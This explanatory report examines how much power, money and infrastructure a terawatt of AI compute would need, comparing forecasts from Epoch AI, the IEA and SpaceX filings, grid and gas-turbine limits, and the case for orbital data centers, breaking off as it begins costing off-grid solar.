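# Scaling AI compute to a terawatt and beyond, and the role of solar energy in space

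## What a terawatt of AI compute means

Artificial intelligence runs on specialized chips that companies install in data centers by the hundred thousand. The industry measures these installations by the electrical power they draw. "Compute" means the hardware for training, which builds a model by adjusting its parameters, and for inference, which runs the finished model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full load together. That is close to the peak electricity demand of New York State. Some forecasts and company plans now reach a terawatt, more than thirty times as much, and several of them put a large part of the hardware in orbit next to the solar panels that would power it. Such a satellite or group of satellites is called an orbital data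 center.

### Watts and watt-hours

A watt is a rate of energy use. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, or 1,000 GW. A watt-hour is an amount of energy. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, describes a kilowatt-hour as one kilowatt generated or used for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so AI compute that draws a terawatt continuously for a year uses 8,760 terawatt-hours (TWh).

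Dividing a country's annual electricity use or generation in TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives its average power in TW. The United States generated 4,430 TWh in 2025, according to Peterson's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026), an average of 0.51 TW. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) gives the think tank Ember's figure for world demand in 2025, 31,779 TWh, an average of 3.6 TW. Data centers, including those that do no AI work, used 788 TWh, according to Energy Institute figures reported in Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*.

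| | Energy over a year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold through 2025, all at full load | 263 TWh | 0.03 TW |
| Data centers of every kind | 788 TWh | 0.09 TW |
| US electricity generation, 2025 | 4,430 TWh | 0.51 TW |
| One terawatt of compute, running nonstop | 8,760 TWh | 1 TW |
| World electricity demand, 2025 | 31,779 TWh | 3.6 TW |

A terawatt of compute would use about twice as much electricity as all US power plants produce, and a bit over a quarter of what the world consumes. The top row is an upper limit, because Epoch AI uses each chip's maximum rated power and chips draw less than that part of the time.

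Figures in this area are often wrong by a factor of a thousand, even in the trade press. Modern Power Systems, a power industry magazine, put US electricity generation in 2025 at 4.43 TWh instead of 4.43 thousand TWh. The mistake is easy to find by dividing by the hours in a year, since 4.43 TWh a year averages about half a gigawatt, roughly the output of one mid-sized power station.

### From gigawatts to chips

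IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. A site with a PUE of 1.25 needs 1.25 GW from the grid to run 1 GW of computers.

One terawatt of IT power can run about 525 million of Nvidia's B300, a widely used AI processor. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses as its unit a cluster of 16 B300s in two servers that draws 30.5 kilowatts. That is 1.9 kilowatts of IT power per chip, including its share of the rest of the server, so one gigawatt runs about 525,000 chips. If the gigawatt is facility power instead, and the PUE is 1.25 (a round number chosen for illustration), only 0.8 GW reaches the computers, enough for about 420,000 chips.

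Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW is facility power. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying the rated power of the bare chips by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and everything else on the site. Applying that 2.5 to a figure that already includes the servers counts them twice. For the B300 cluster, it would give 76 kilowatts of facility power, compared with 38 using a PUE of 1.25.

None of these figures measures how much work the chips do. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google cut the energy used per query to its Gemini models by a factor of 33 in one year. A terawatt of chips in the 2030s would presumably do far more work than a terawatt of B300s.

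### Installed capacity and annual addition

Installed capacity is all the compute in place at one time, measured in gigawatts or terawatts. Annual addition is what companies add each year, measured in gigawatts or terawatts per year. Because hardware wears out, steady additions increase installed capacity only until retirements match additions. Installed capacity then stays at the annual addition multiplied by the hardware's lifetime.

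Nishball and colleagues assume that an orbital data center lasts five years. On that assumption:

- Adding 100 GW a year leads to 500 GW in orbit after five years, and no more than that afterwards.
- Holding 1 TW in orbit takes 200 GW of new satellites every year, indefinitely.
- Adding 1 TW a year leads to 5 TW, which is more than the average power of all the electricity the world uses today.

Someone who forgets retirement would conclude that 100 GW a year reaches a terawatt in ten years. With five-year satellites it never does.

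News coverage often confuses total computing capacity with the capacity added each year. In February 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, spoke of eventually launching 1 TW of computing satellites per year. The website 3DTested reported the figure and said it "would make this orbital data center the most powerful one" run by any AI company, which treats a yearly rate as the size of a single installation. A 1 TW installation could be built by adding 50 GW a year for twenty years, if the hardware lasted that long. Launching 1 TW a year would add more than thirty times the combined capacity of all AI chips sold through 2025 every twelve months.

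### How the idea developed

The idea of collecting solar energy in space is much older than the AI industry. Isaac Asimov's 1941 short story "Reason" is set on a station that gathers sunlight and beams the energy to the planets. In 1968, the engineer Peter Glaser proposed in the journal *Science* that satellites could convert sunlight into electricity and send it to receivers on the ground as microwaves. The term "space-based solar power" usually refers to schemes of this kind, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe sending the energy back to Earth as a major obstacle to them.

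An orbital data center avoids that transfer by using the electricity where the panels produce it and sending only data to the ground. In September 2024 the startup Starcloud, formerly Lumen Orbit, published a white paper proposing several gigawatts of AI compute in orbit. Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, an older data center chip, in November 2025, and according to The Next Web it used the chip the following month to run a language model and to train one. This was a first, but a single H100 draws less than a kilowatt, and a terawatt is more than a billion times that.

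Also in November 2025, Google presented Project Suncatcher, its research program on AI computing in orbit. The paper by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describes a design in which small satellites fly close together, linked by laser. Its worked example has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer. In January 2026, SpaceX applied for a US license for its own computing satellites. On February 2, it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, citing orbital data centers as a reason.

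Google and SpaceX both chose the dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path along the line between day and night. The orbit's plane turns once a year, in step with Earth's movement around the Sun, so the panels stay in sunlight almost all the time. Nishball and colleagues put the time in shadow at up to 35 minutes a day, compared with about 40% of the time for a satellite in a typical low orbit.

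### The published targets

Musk's statement on the xAI merger contains the calculation behind most later figures. A million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of compute per tonne, would provide 100 GW a year. The news site LatestLY omitted the number before "kilowatts" in its version of the statement; at one kilowatt per tonne, the total would be only 1 GW. The statement also includes a larger figure of 1 TW a year. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk also predicted space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute within two to three years.

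SpaceX then put the smaller figure in its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It filed the original on May 20, 2026, and a revision, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on June 1. Nishball and colleagues quote the sentence from the original, along with a forecast Musk gave on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February.

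| Date | Origin | Wording | Kind of figure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google, Project Suncatcher | "terawatts of compute capacity" | Installed capacity that could fit in the dawn-dusk band | None |
| February 2, 2026 | Musk, merger statement | "would add 100 gigawatts of AI compute capacity annually" | Annual addition | None |
| February 2, 2026 | Musk, merger statement | "there is a path to launching 1 TW/year from Earth" | Annual addition | None ("ultimately") |
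| February 2026 | Musk, podcast | "a few hundred gigawatts per year of AI in space and rising" | Annual addition | About five years |
| May 20, 2026 | SpaceX, original S-1 | "launch 100 gigawatts of compute to space each year" | Annual addition | None ("over time") |
| June 1, 2026 | SpaceX, amended S-1 | "launch 100 gigawatts of AI compute capacity on solar-powered satellites each year" | Annual addition | None |

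Only the podcast forecast has a date, and it is well above the target in the filing. SpaceX has legal reasons to be careful in an S-1, and its statements there are noticeably more cautious than its chief executive's. It expects to deploy its first computing satellites "as early as 2028", but warns investors that the timeline for 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine". It adds that about 10 GW a year, a tenth of the goal, would still make an attractive business. At that rate, if satellites last five years, total capacity would level off at 50 GW, a twentieth of a terawatt.

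The amended filing also compares 100 GW with about one fifth of US annual power production. The arithmetic is correct, since 100 GW running for a year uses 876 TWh, but 100 GW is only one year's launches. After five years at that pace, the satellites in orbit would draw about as much power as the United States generates on average.

SpaceX's 100 GW goal probably refers to IT power, because the calculation behind it uses kilowatts of compute per tonne. The filing mostly uses the term "compute power", which also suggests IT power, but in one place it uses "power to orbit", which could mean the full output of the solar panels. If the goal is 100 GW of IT power, the panels have to deliver somewhat more than that to cover cooling pumps, communications and electrical losses.

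SpaceX has separate ambitions to make chips through Terafab, a planned factory project with a long-term goal of a terawatt of hardware a year, and to build satellites on the Moon, which would go beyond anything in the table.

To test these figures, this report first covers how much power the growth in compute would require and which power plants on Earth might supply it, because computing in orbit has to compete with computing on the ground. It then covers chip production, since a chip shortage would limit both. The next topics are the choice between beaming energy down and computing in orbit, the size of the panels and radiators, the number of launches, the kinds of AI work that suit a satellite, and the cost. Crowded orbits, effects on the atmosphere and regulation could still stop a project that is feasible in all these respects, so there is little point in considering more than one terawatt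 until those are addressed.

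## Projecting power demand from compute growth

The simplest way to project AI's power demand is to divide the growth in compute by the growth in energy efficiency. Compute here means the operations per second that all AI chips can perform, and efficiency means the operations per second they can perform per watt.

> growth in power = growth in compute ÷ growth in energy efficiency

All of these are yearly factors, so a 40% gain is 1.4. If compute triples in a year while chips become 1.5 times as efficient, power doubles. The time to reach a given level of power is then:

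> years to target = ln(target ÷ start) ÷ ln(yearly growth in power)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. An increase from 30 GW to 1 TW is a factor of 33.3, and ln(33.3) is 3.51. If power doubles every year, the divisor is ln(2), or 0.69, and power reaches 1 TW after 5.1 years.

### Three paths from 30 GW

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts compute in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations (a low-precision kind common in AI) that a chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. The sales figures come from company accounts, analysts and press reports. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

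Using data from January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to quarterly sales and found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, it reported that the compute chipmakers add each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5 times a year. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips. The older estimate includes that rush, so 2.5 is the better guide to future growth. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

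Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that efficiency doubles about every two years.

| Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Power growth | Time from 30 GW to 1 TW | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4 years | End of 2029 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 6 years | End of 2031 |
| 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 10 years | 2036 |

The last row assumes a slowdown, and Epoch AI has not published such a rate. The table includes it because no exponential trend in a physical industry lasts forever, and this one is based on only a few years of data.

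### What changes the answer

An error in the starting point has little effect on the projected date. The 30 GW estimate multiplies processor power by 2.5, which is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, where processors use about 40% of an AI data center's power. Epoch AI's page on chip sales gives a multiplier of roughly two, which would lower the starting point to 24 GW and delay the terawatt on the middle path by less than five months.

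Data centers also draw less than their rated power. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, the chips sold through 2025 would draw 18–24 GW. Starting from 18 GW, the middle path would take about ten months longer to reach a terawatt of actual consumption. Growth of 1.4 times a year instead of 1.8 would add more than four years.

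The 40% annual growth rate for efficiency is uncertain. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the efficiency of AI processors doubled every three years, which is 26% a year. Its table of chip sales gives a similar rate. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip in early 2022, needs about 1,270 watts to provide one H100-equivalent, compared with 700 watts for the H100 and about 550 for the B300, a leading chip of late 2025. Efficiency therefore improved by about 25% a year, with most of the gain between the A100 and the H100. If efficiency grows by 25% and compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, power doubles annually and reaches a terawatt in five years instead of six.

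Both rates must also refer to the same kind of computation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Much of the 4.6 comes from chips doing more agent work for each 8-bit operation they are rated for, which takes no extra power. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 would therefore wrongly suggest that power demand more than triples every year.

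### Sales and the installed total

The 3.3 and 2.5 in the table are growth rates for quarterly sales, although Epoch AI's page on the older figure describes it as growth in "total available computing capacity". If sales grow at a steady rate for many years, the installed total grows at the same rate. When sales growth changes, growth in the total follows with a delay.

The installed total of chips can keep growing rapidly for some time after sales have stopped growing. Suppose chipmakers sell 100 units this year after a long run of 3.3-fold annual growth, bringing the installed total to about 143. If sales grow 2.5-fold to 250 next year, the total grows 2.7-fold to 393. If sales then stay at 250 a year, the total still grows 1.6-fold in the following year and 1.4-fold in the year after.

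Epoch AI's figures roughly fit this pattern, with capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year and sales 2.5-fold. The growth rate also depends on the period measured, as Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown only 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

Power demand can also be estimated without efficiency figures, by adding up the rated power of the chips. In the January 2026 table, the chips that buyers had received by the end of September 2024 add up to about 4.1 GW, or 10 GW with the multiplier of 2.5. Fifteen months later the total, with the same multiplier, was 30 GW, so power grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. This growth rate is probably a little high, because the table leaves out chips from before 2022 and some early sales by Nvidia's competitors.

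Chips also take time to install, so the number in use lags behind the number sold. Epoch AI ignores chip retirements, which is reasonable while each year's sales are much larger than those of a few years before. On the slow path, this would become a serious omission.

### Does 2026 fit the trend?

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's database of large AI data centers covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered 44% of global AI compute. If that share still holds and also applies to power, AI data centers worldwide had about 46 GW of facility power in November.

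Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, the fast path would have reached about 66 GW by then, the middle path 51 GW and the slow path 41 GW. The 46 GW estimate is rough because the share may have risen with the extra sites, which would make the true total smaller, and because the 30 GW includes chips still waiting for installation, which makes growth look slower than it was. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the fast path.

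The largest single site has grown faster than that. Epoch AI finds that the highest IT power at any one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a factor of 2.3 a year, and the highest compute has doubled every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year. Dividing compute growth by power growth gives an efficiency gain of 43% a year, close to the usual 40%. These rates are a poor basis for a global projection, though, because the largest site also grows when a company concentrates its chips in one place.

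Construction plans also fall short of the ten-month doubling. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in late November, had 1.25 GW of IT power. Doubling every ten months from there would bring the record to about 4.3 GW by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.26 GW planned for that quarter. The ranking includes only sites where construction has started. Some builders go from empty land to a working data center in under two years, so a larger site could still be ready in time if construction starts soon.

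### Forecasts built from electricity use and construction

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much slower growth. According to IEA figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, including 155 TWh at AI-focused sites, and will use 945 TWh in 2030, including 465 TWh for AI. The AI figures correspond to average draws of 18 GW and 53 GW, or growth of 25% a year. At that rate, going from 30 GW to a terawatt would take 16 years.

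The figure of 788 TWh for data centers in 2025, cited earlier in this report, comes from S&P Global via the Energy Institute. Our World in Data attributes almost two thirds of the gap between this figure and the IEA's to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. The rest is probably due to different methods, because S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how much of it is in use.

The IEA and Epoch AI mostly agree about 2025 but disagree more about the next five years. Epoch AI estimates that capacity rose from about 13 GW to 30 GW during 2025, averaging about 20 GW. At 60–80% of that average, actual draw would be 12–16 GW, slightly below the IEA's 18 GW.

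The IEA's model extends an American one that combines equipment shipments with assumptions about how heavily operators use the equipment, according to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*. The agency also gives weight to physical obstacles, and its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes shortages of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a reviewer of the agency's previous report, says the 2026 update raised the central forecast for 2030 only from 945 to 950 TWh and lowered the near-term part of its highest scenario because of limits on construction. Our World in Data notes that some consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand. The IEA's forecast for AI sites is far below the recent trend in chip sales.

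Nishball and colleagues add up the sources of power that data center builders could use, including grid connections, converted bitcoin mines, on-site generators and new factories for electrical equipment. They find that capacity outside China could rise from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030. This estimate is deliberately optimistic. It includes data centers that do no AI work and some power sources that no company has yet announced. Even so, capacity would grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year, the same rate as in the slow path.

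| Forecast | What it measures | Start | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, all data centers | Average draw, world | 55 GW (2025) | 108 GW | 1.14 |
| IEA, AI-focused sites | Average draw, world | 18 GW (2025) | 53 GW | 1.25 |
| Nishball and colleagues | Capacity of all data centers outside China | 89 GW (2026) | Up to 338 GW | 1.4 |
| Middle path | Capacity for AI, world | 30 GW (end of 2025) | 567 GW (end of year) | 1.8 |

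Differences in scope explain part of the spread. The middle path's 567 GW of capacity would amount to an average draw of roughly 250–350 GW over the year, which is still at least five times the IEA's figure for AI.

Experts mix up capacity and average draw too. Nishball and colleagues write that AI might use around 7% of the world's electricity in 2030 in an accelerated scenario, and equate this with 380 GW of continuous demand. If world demand grows 3% a year from its 2025 average of 3.6 TW, 7% of 2030 demand is about 295 GW. The 380 GW is probably the capacity that would draw this much on average.

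A growth rate and a forecast can also be inconsistent within one article. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data center power requirements have roughly doubled every year, and that AI data centers in the United States could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. If half of the 30 GW was in the United States at the end of 2025, annual doubling would bring the country to 480 GW by the end of 2030, while reaching 100 GW would take growth of less than 50% a year.

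Announced projects are the least reliable basis for a forecast. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that companies will build half of the proposed data centers larger than 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. It concludes that operators will use 25% of the planned power. Under these assumptions, 25% is a minimum, because the sites that fall short of their plans would still use some power.

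### An older forecast

Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. Another 17% increase would bring 2026 to about 570 TWh. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites an estimate that they could approach 1,050 TWh that year, nearly twice as much. The estimate looks too high even if it includes cryptocurrency, because the Energy Institute's total with cryptocurrency, 788 TWh, would have to grow by a third in one year to reach it.

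Forecasts for individual sites a few months ahead are more accurate, but can still be wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and that Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene would each have about a million by October and November. In late November, Abilene was on target, but Colossus 2 had almost 1.5 million and Prometheus only 770,000. Epoch AI had satellite images and permits for all three sites, which were already under construction, while a projection to 2031 has to cover sites that nobody has chosen yet.

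### Checking the money

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW data center on Earth costs $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. At that rate, a terawatt would cost $35–60 trillion to build. Other figures support the per-gigawatt range. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of a cluster of 16 B300s, including its share of the building, at $1.4 million, or about $46 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1.1 GW and $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Amazon uses its own chips there, which cost much less than Nvidia's.

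The lower end of the cost range looks too low for Nvidia's chips. Van Berkel allows $12–20 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, but 525,000 B300s at Epoch AI's price of $43,000 each would cost about $23 billion, excluding servers.

On an exponential path, most of the spending comes at the end:

| Power growth | Added in 2026 | Cost in 2026 | Added in the last year before 1 TW | Cost in that year |
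|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 42 GW | $1.5–2.5 trillion | 583 GW | $20–35 trillion |
| 1.8 | 24 GW | $0.8–1.4 trillion | 444 GW | $16–27 trillion |
| 1.4 | 12 GW | $0.4–0.7 trillion | 286 GW | $10–17 trillion |

The IEA reports that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and would increase this by 75% in 2026, which comes to at least $700 billion. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud and internet companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute. If everyone else spends in proportion to their share of compute, the total for 2026 is about $1 trillion, some of which pays for things other than AI. This is enough for the slow path and perhaps the middle one, but too little for the fast path.

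World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and about a quarter of it goes into investment of every kind, including homes, roads and factories. On the fast path, AI would take most or all of that investment in the last year. It would take at least half on the middle path and a third or more on the slow path.

Spending could also grow quickly. If it rose by 75% a year from the current $700 billion, the cumulative total would pass $35 trillion in 2032. But Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, growth depends on savings, lenders and new investors.

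Investors have become more nervous about AI. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and Reuters reported worries about financing and the returns on AI spending (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). The fall in share prices need not end the growth in compute. An August 2026 case study of the AI company Anthropic in Epoch AI's newsletter concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. That may well be true for the next gigawatts, but to reach a terawatt, lenders and shareholders would have to provide tens of trillions of dollars, and they will want evidence of revenue long before they have provided it all.

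Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI capacity can bring in $12–13 billion a year. They put the full cost of owning and running a B300 cluster on Earth at $27,724 a month, which works out at about $11 billion a year per gigawatt, so the margin is not large. At the same prices, a terawatt would have to earn $12–13 trillion a year, about a tenth of world output. If wages make up half of world output, that is about a fifth of all wages. Companies that rent chips from the data centers' owners would have to charge their own customers even more to make a profit.

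Current spending by AI companies is far smaller. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Paying for a terawatt would take about 300 customers of that size. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If those rates continued, the two companies could cover a good part of the bill in the early 2030s. For that to happen, AI would have to do a large share of the world's paid work or create a comparable amount of new output.

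The middle path assumes that the amount of power buyers pay for grows 1.8-fold every year until 2031. By then, their annual spending on new data centers would be at least fifteen times the 2026 total. Sustaining this growth would take less revenue if hardware became cheaper, but a glut of compute would reduce the revenue available.

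## Checking whether power plants on Earth can meet the demand

On the middle path above, which reaches a terawatt at the end of 2031, builders would have to add 444 GW in the final year. Whether power plants on Earth can supply this depends on how much each source of electricity can add, at what cost and how soon. Nishball and colleagues estimate this for four sources, in the order builders would use them, and most of the figures below are theirs.

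| Source | Amount available | Cost per megawatt | Wait | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | Enough for about 106 GW of data centers by 2027, including existing ones | $12–15 million | Up to about 7 years | Studies, power lines, substations |
| Converted sites | 8–10 GW | $10–15 million | Short, because the connection exists | Few suitable sites |
| Generation at the data center | 26 GW confirmed by 2030, possibly tens of GW a year | $15–20 million | Months to about 5 years | Turbine supply, air permits |
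| New factories for power equipment | No fixed limit | Over $20 million | Years | Transformer steel, copper, skilled workers |

The costs appear to cover the whole data center except its computing equipment. A 30.5-kilowatt B300 cluster costs $1.4 million, of which about $1 million pays for the computers. The remaining $0.4 million works out to about $13 million per megawatt.

The first three rows add up to about 140 GW. More than half of the 338 GW that Nishball and colleagues consider possible outside China by 2030 would therefore have to come from later grid connections, unannounced projects and new factories.

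### Grid connections

Before a US grid operator connects a power plant or a large data center, it simulates how the new connection would change power flows at peak demand. If some lines would overload, the utility has to upgrade them first. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains why this takes so long. Operators handle requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue, so developers file speculative requests and submit the same project at several locations. When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it. The median wait for a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centers wait in a separate queue, which takes about seven years in Northern Virginia.

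The queue to connect to a grid is a poor measure of future demand. In October 2025, data centers totaling 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. But developers have withdrawn 72% of the US connection requests filed since 2000. If the Texas data centers drop out at the same rate, about 40 GW will remain.

Spare capacity on US grids is shrinking. Nishball and colleagues estimate that in 2021 regional grids had 70.2 GW of reliable supply beyond what they needed for peak demand and reserves. By 2025 the margin had fallen to 18.3 GW, and they expect a shortfall of about 40 GW by 2030.

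This shortfall applies only to the few hours a year when demand peaks. The rest of the time, many plants and lines are idle. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could free up 76 GW if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times, which equals losing 22 hours of full-power operation a year. A 1 GW site with annual revenue of $12–13 billion would lose about $30 million a year, far less than the cost of building a new power plant. Ostrovsky adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

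### Converted sites and on-site generation

Bitcoin mines already have grid connections and substations, and some have usable cooling equipment. Five mining companies have contracts to convert about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and 5 GW by the end of 2027. Other firms obtain a grid connection for a site and then sell the site to a data center builder. These sites are useful for a few years, but together they provide about 1% of a terawatt.

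Data center builders who cannot wait for the grid generate their own electricity. According to Works in Progress, xAI's Memphis data center could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. It brought the first 140 MW of the data center online in 122 days. Nishball and colleagues expect on-site generation to provide half of all new AI data center power by 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025.

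The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates more cautiously that 15–27 GW of on-site gas may power data centers by 2030. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the US projects have begun clearing land or building. On-site plants also need spare capacity, because the power draw of AI servers can swing by more than half of its maximum within a second and there is no grid to supply power when a turbine fails. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data center would need 1.3–1.7 GW of generators for reliable supply.

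### New factories

Gas turbine makers already have several years of work ahead. Orders and reservations at GE Vernova, one of the three largest manufacturers, rose from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025 and reached 116 GW by mid-2026. The company expects at least 125 GW by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026) and is now taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). These figures include all types of customers, and a reservation is a weaker commitment than an order.

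GE Vernova's backlog gives a rough estimate of world gas turbine production. To deliver 116 GW between mid-2026 and the end of 2030, the company would have to supply about 26 GW a year. If that is a third of the world's gas turbines, the world makes somewhat under 80 GW a year. Supplying the 444 GW in the last year of the middle path from on-site gas would take 580–750 GW of turbines, seven to ten times that production.

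More recent evidence is mixed. FinanzNachrichten's *GE Vernova* (2026) reports that the company's third-quarter orders rose 96% to $29.3 billion, a total that covers all its products. The headline of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests that demand for turbines has weakened slightly.

Transformers are harder to avoid than turbines because both grid connections and on-site plants need them. Their cores require a special steel that only a few companies make. Builders could also run short of electricians and other skilled workers, although prefabricated data centers can cut on-site work by more than half.

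### The dispute over a power shortage

Musk predicts that space will soon be the cheapest place to run AI, partly because he claims that slow permits and shortages of power and turbines will stop growth on the ground. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity.

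By contrast, in a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Nishball and colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. They compare the fear of a power shortage with the "peak oil" theory, which predicted that oil production would soon hit a geological limit. Instead, higher prices made it profitable to drill more difficult fields. They likewise expect buyers of power for data centers to move to more expensive sources as the cheap ones run out.

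A builder who waits a year for a cheaper grid connection gives up $12–13 billion in revenue, more than on-site power would add to costs. On-site generation adds $3–5 billion to a construction bill of about $46 billion. The power itself costs $110–170 per megawatt-hour, while grid power can already reach $150 in major US markets. At $150, a gigawatt running nonstop costs $1.3 billion a year. Paying $170 instead would add $175 million a year, less than 2% of the $11 billion a year it takes to own and run a gigawatt of B300s.

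But there is a limit to what buyers can pay. A price of $300 per megawatt-hour would add $1.3 billion a year to electricity costs and eliminate most of the profit.

Turbine orders rose 70% worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA, which shows that buyers are willing to pay. But a turbine reserved for 2031 can't supply power in 2028. Manufacturers have a strong reason to expand, but they may expand slowly because the boom could end before new factories pay off.

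Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) cites an industry tracker's estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025. At $35–60 billion per gigawatt, including chips, this is about 2–3 GW. If the estimate leaves out chips, it could be 7–8 GW. Some of the delayed projects will still go ahead. By comparison, AI data centers worldwide added about 17 GW in 2025.

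The opposition could grow, because data centers can affect people's electricity bills and health. On PJM, the largest US grid, the annual cost of reserving enough generating capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76%, and a market monitor cited by Ostrovsky found that data centers caused up to a quarter of the increase. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose sharply near xAI's turbines. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, warns that critics are turning to bans and caps where technical fixes would work better.

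A moratorium in one county mostly moves the project to another. To stop growth, restrictions would have to cover most of the places with suitable land and power. Nishball and colleagues model something like this in their "Elon Musk scenario", where annual additions on the ground peak in 2028 and stay low for decades. Expensive turbines could cause a few slow years, but decades of low growth would probably require lasting political restrictions in many countries.

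Sources disagree partly because some claims concern one site and others concern the whole country. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) finds local bottlenecks in US grid data but no national shortage of electricity. A company can wait years to connect a site in Virginia while the national total keeps growing. Nishball and colleagues expect data center capacity to grow faster than the supply of chips over the next few years.

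### A terawatt of off-grid solar

A data center with its own solar panels and batteries needs neither a grid connection nor a gas turbine. Forethought assumes that supplying one kilowatt continuously takes 4,643 watts of panels and 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries. The panels deliver an average of 28% of their rated power because of nights, clouds and the angle of the Sun. The batteries can run the data center through 80 hours of bad weather.

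For a terawatt, a billion times as much, the totals are:

- **Panels:** 4.6 TW of rated power
- **Batteries:** 80 TWh of storage
- **Cost:** $20,307 per kilowatt, or $20 trillion

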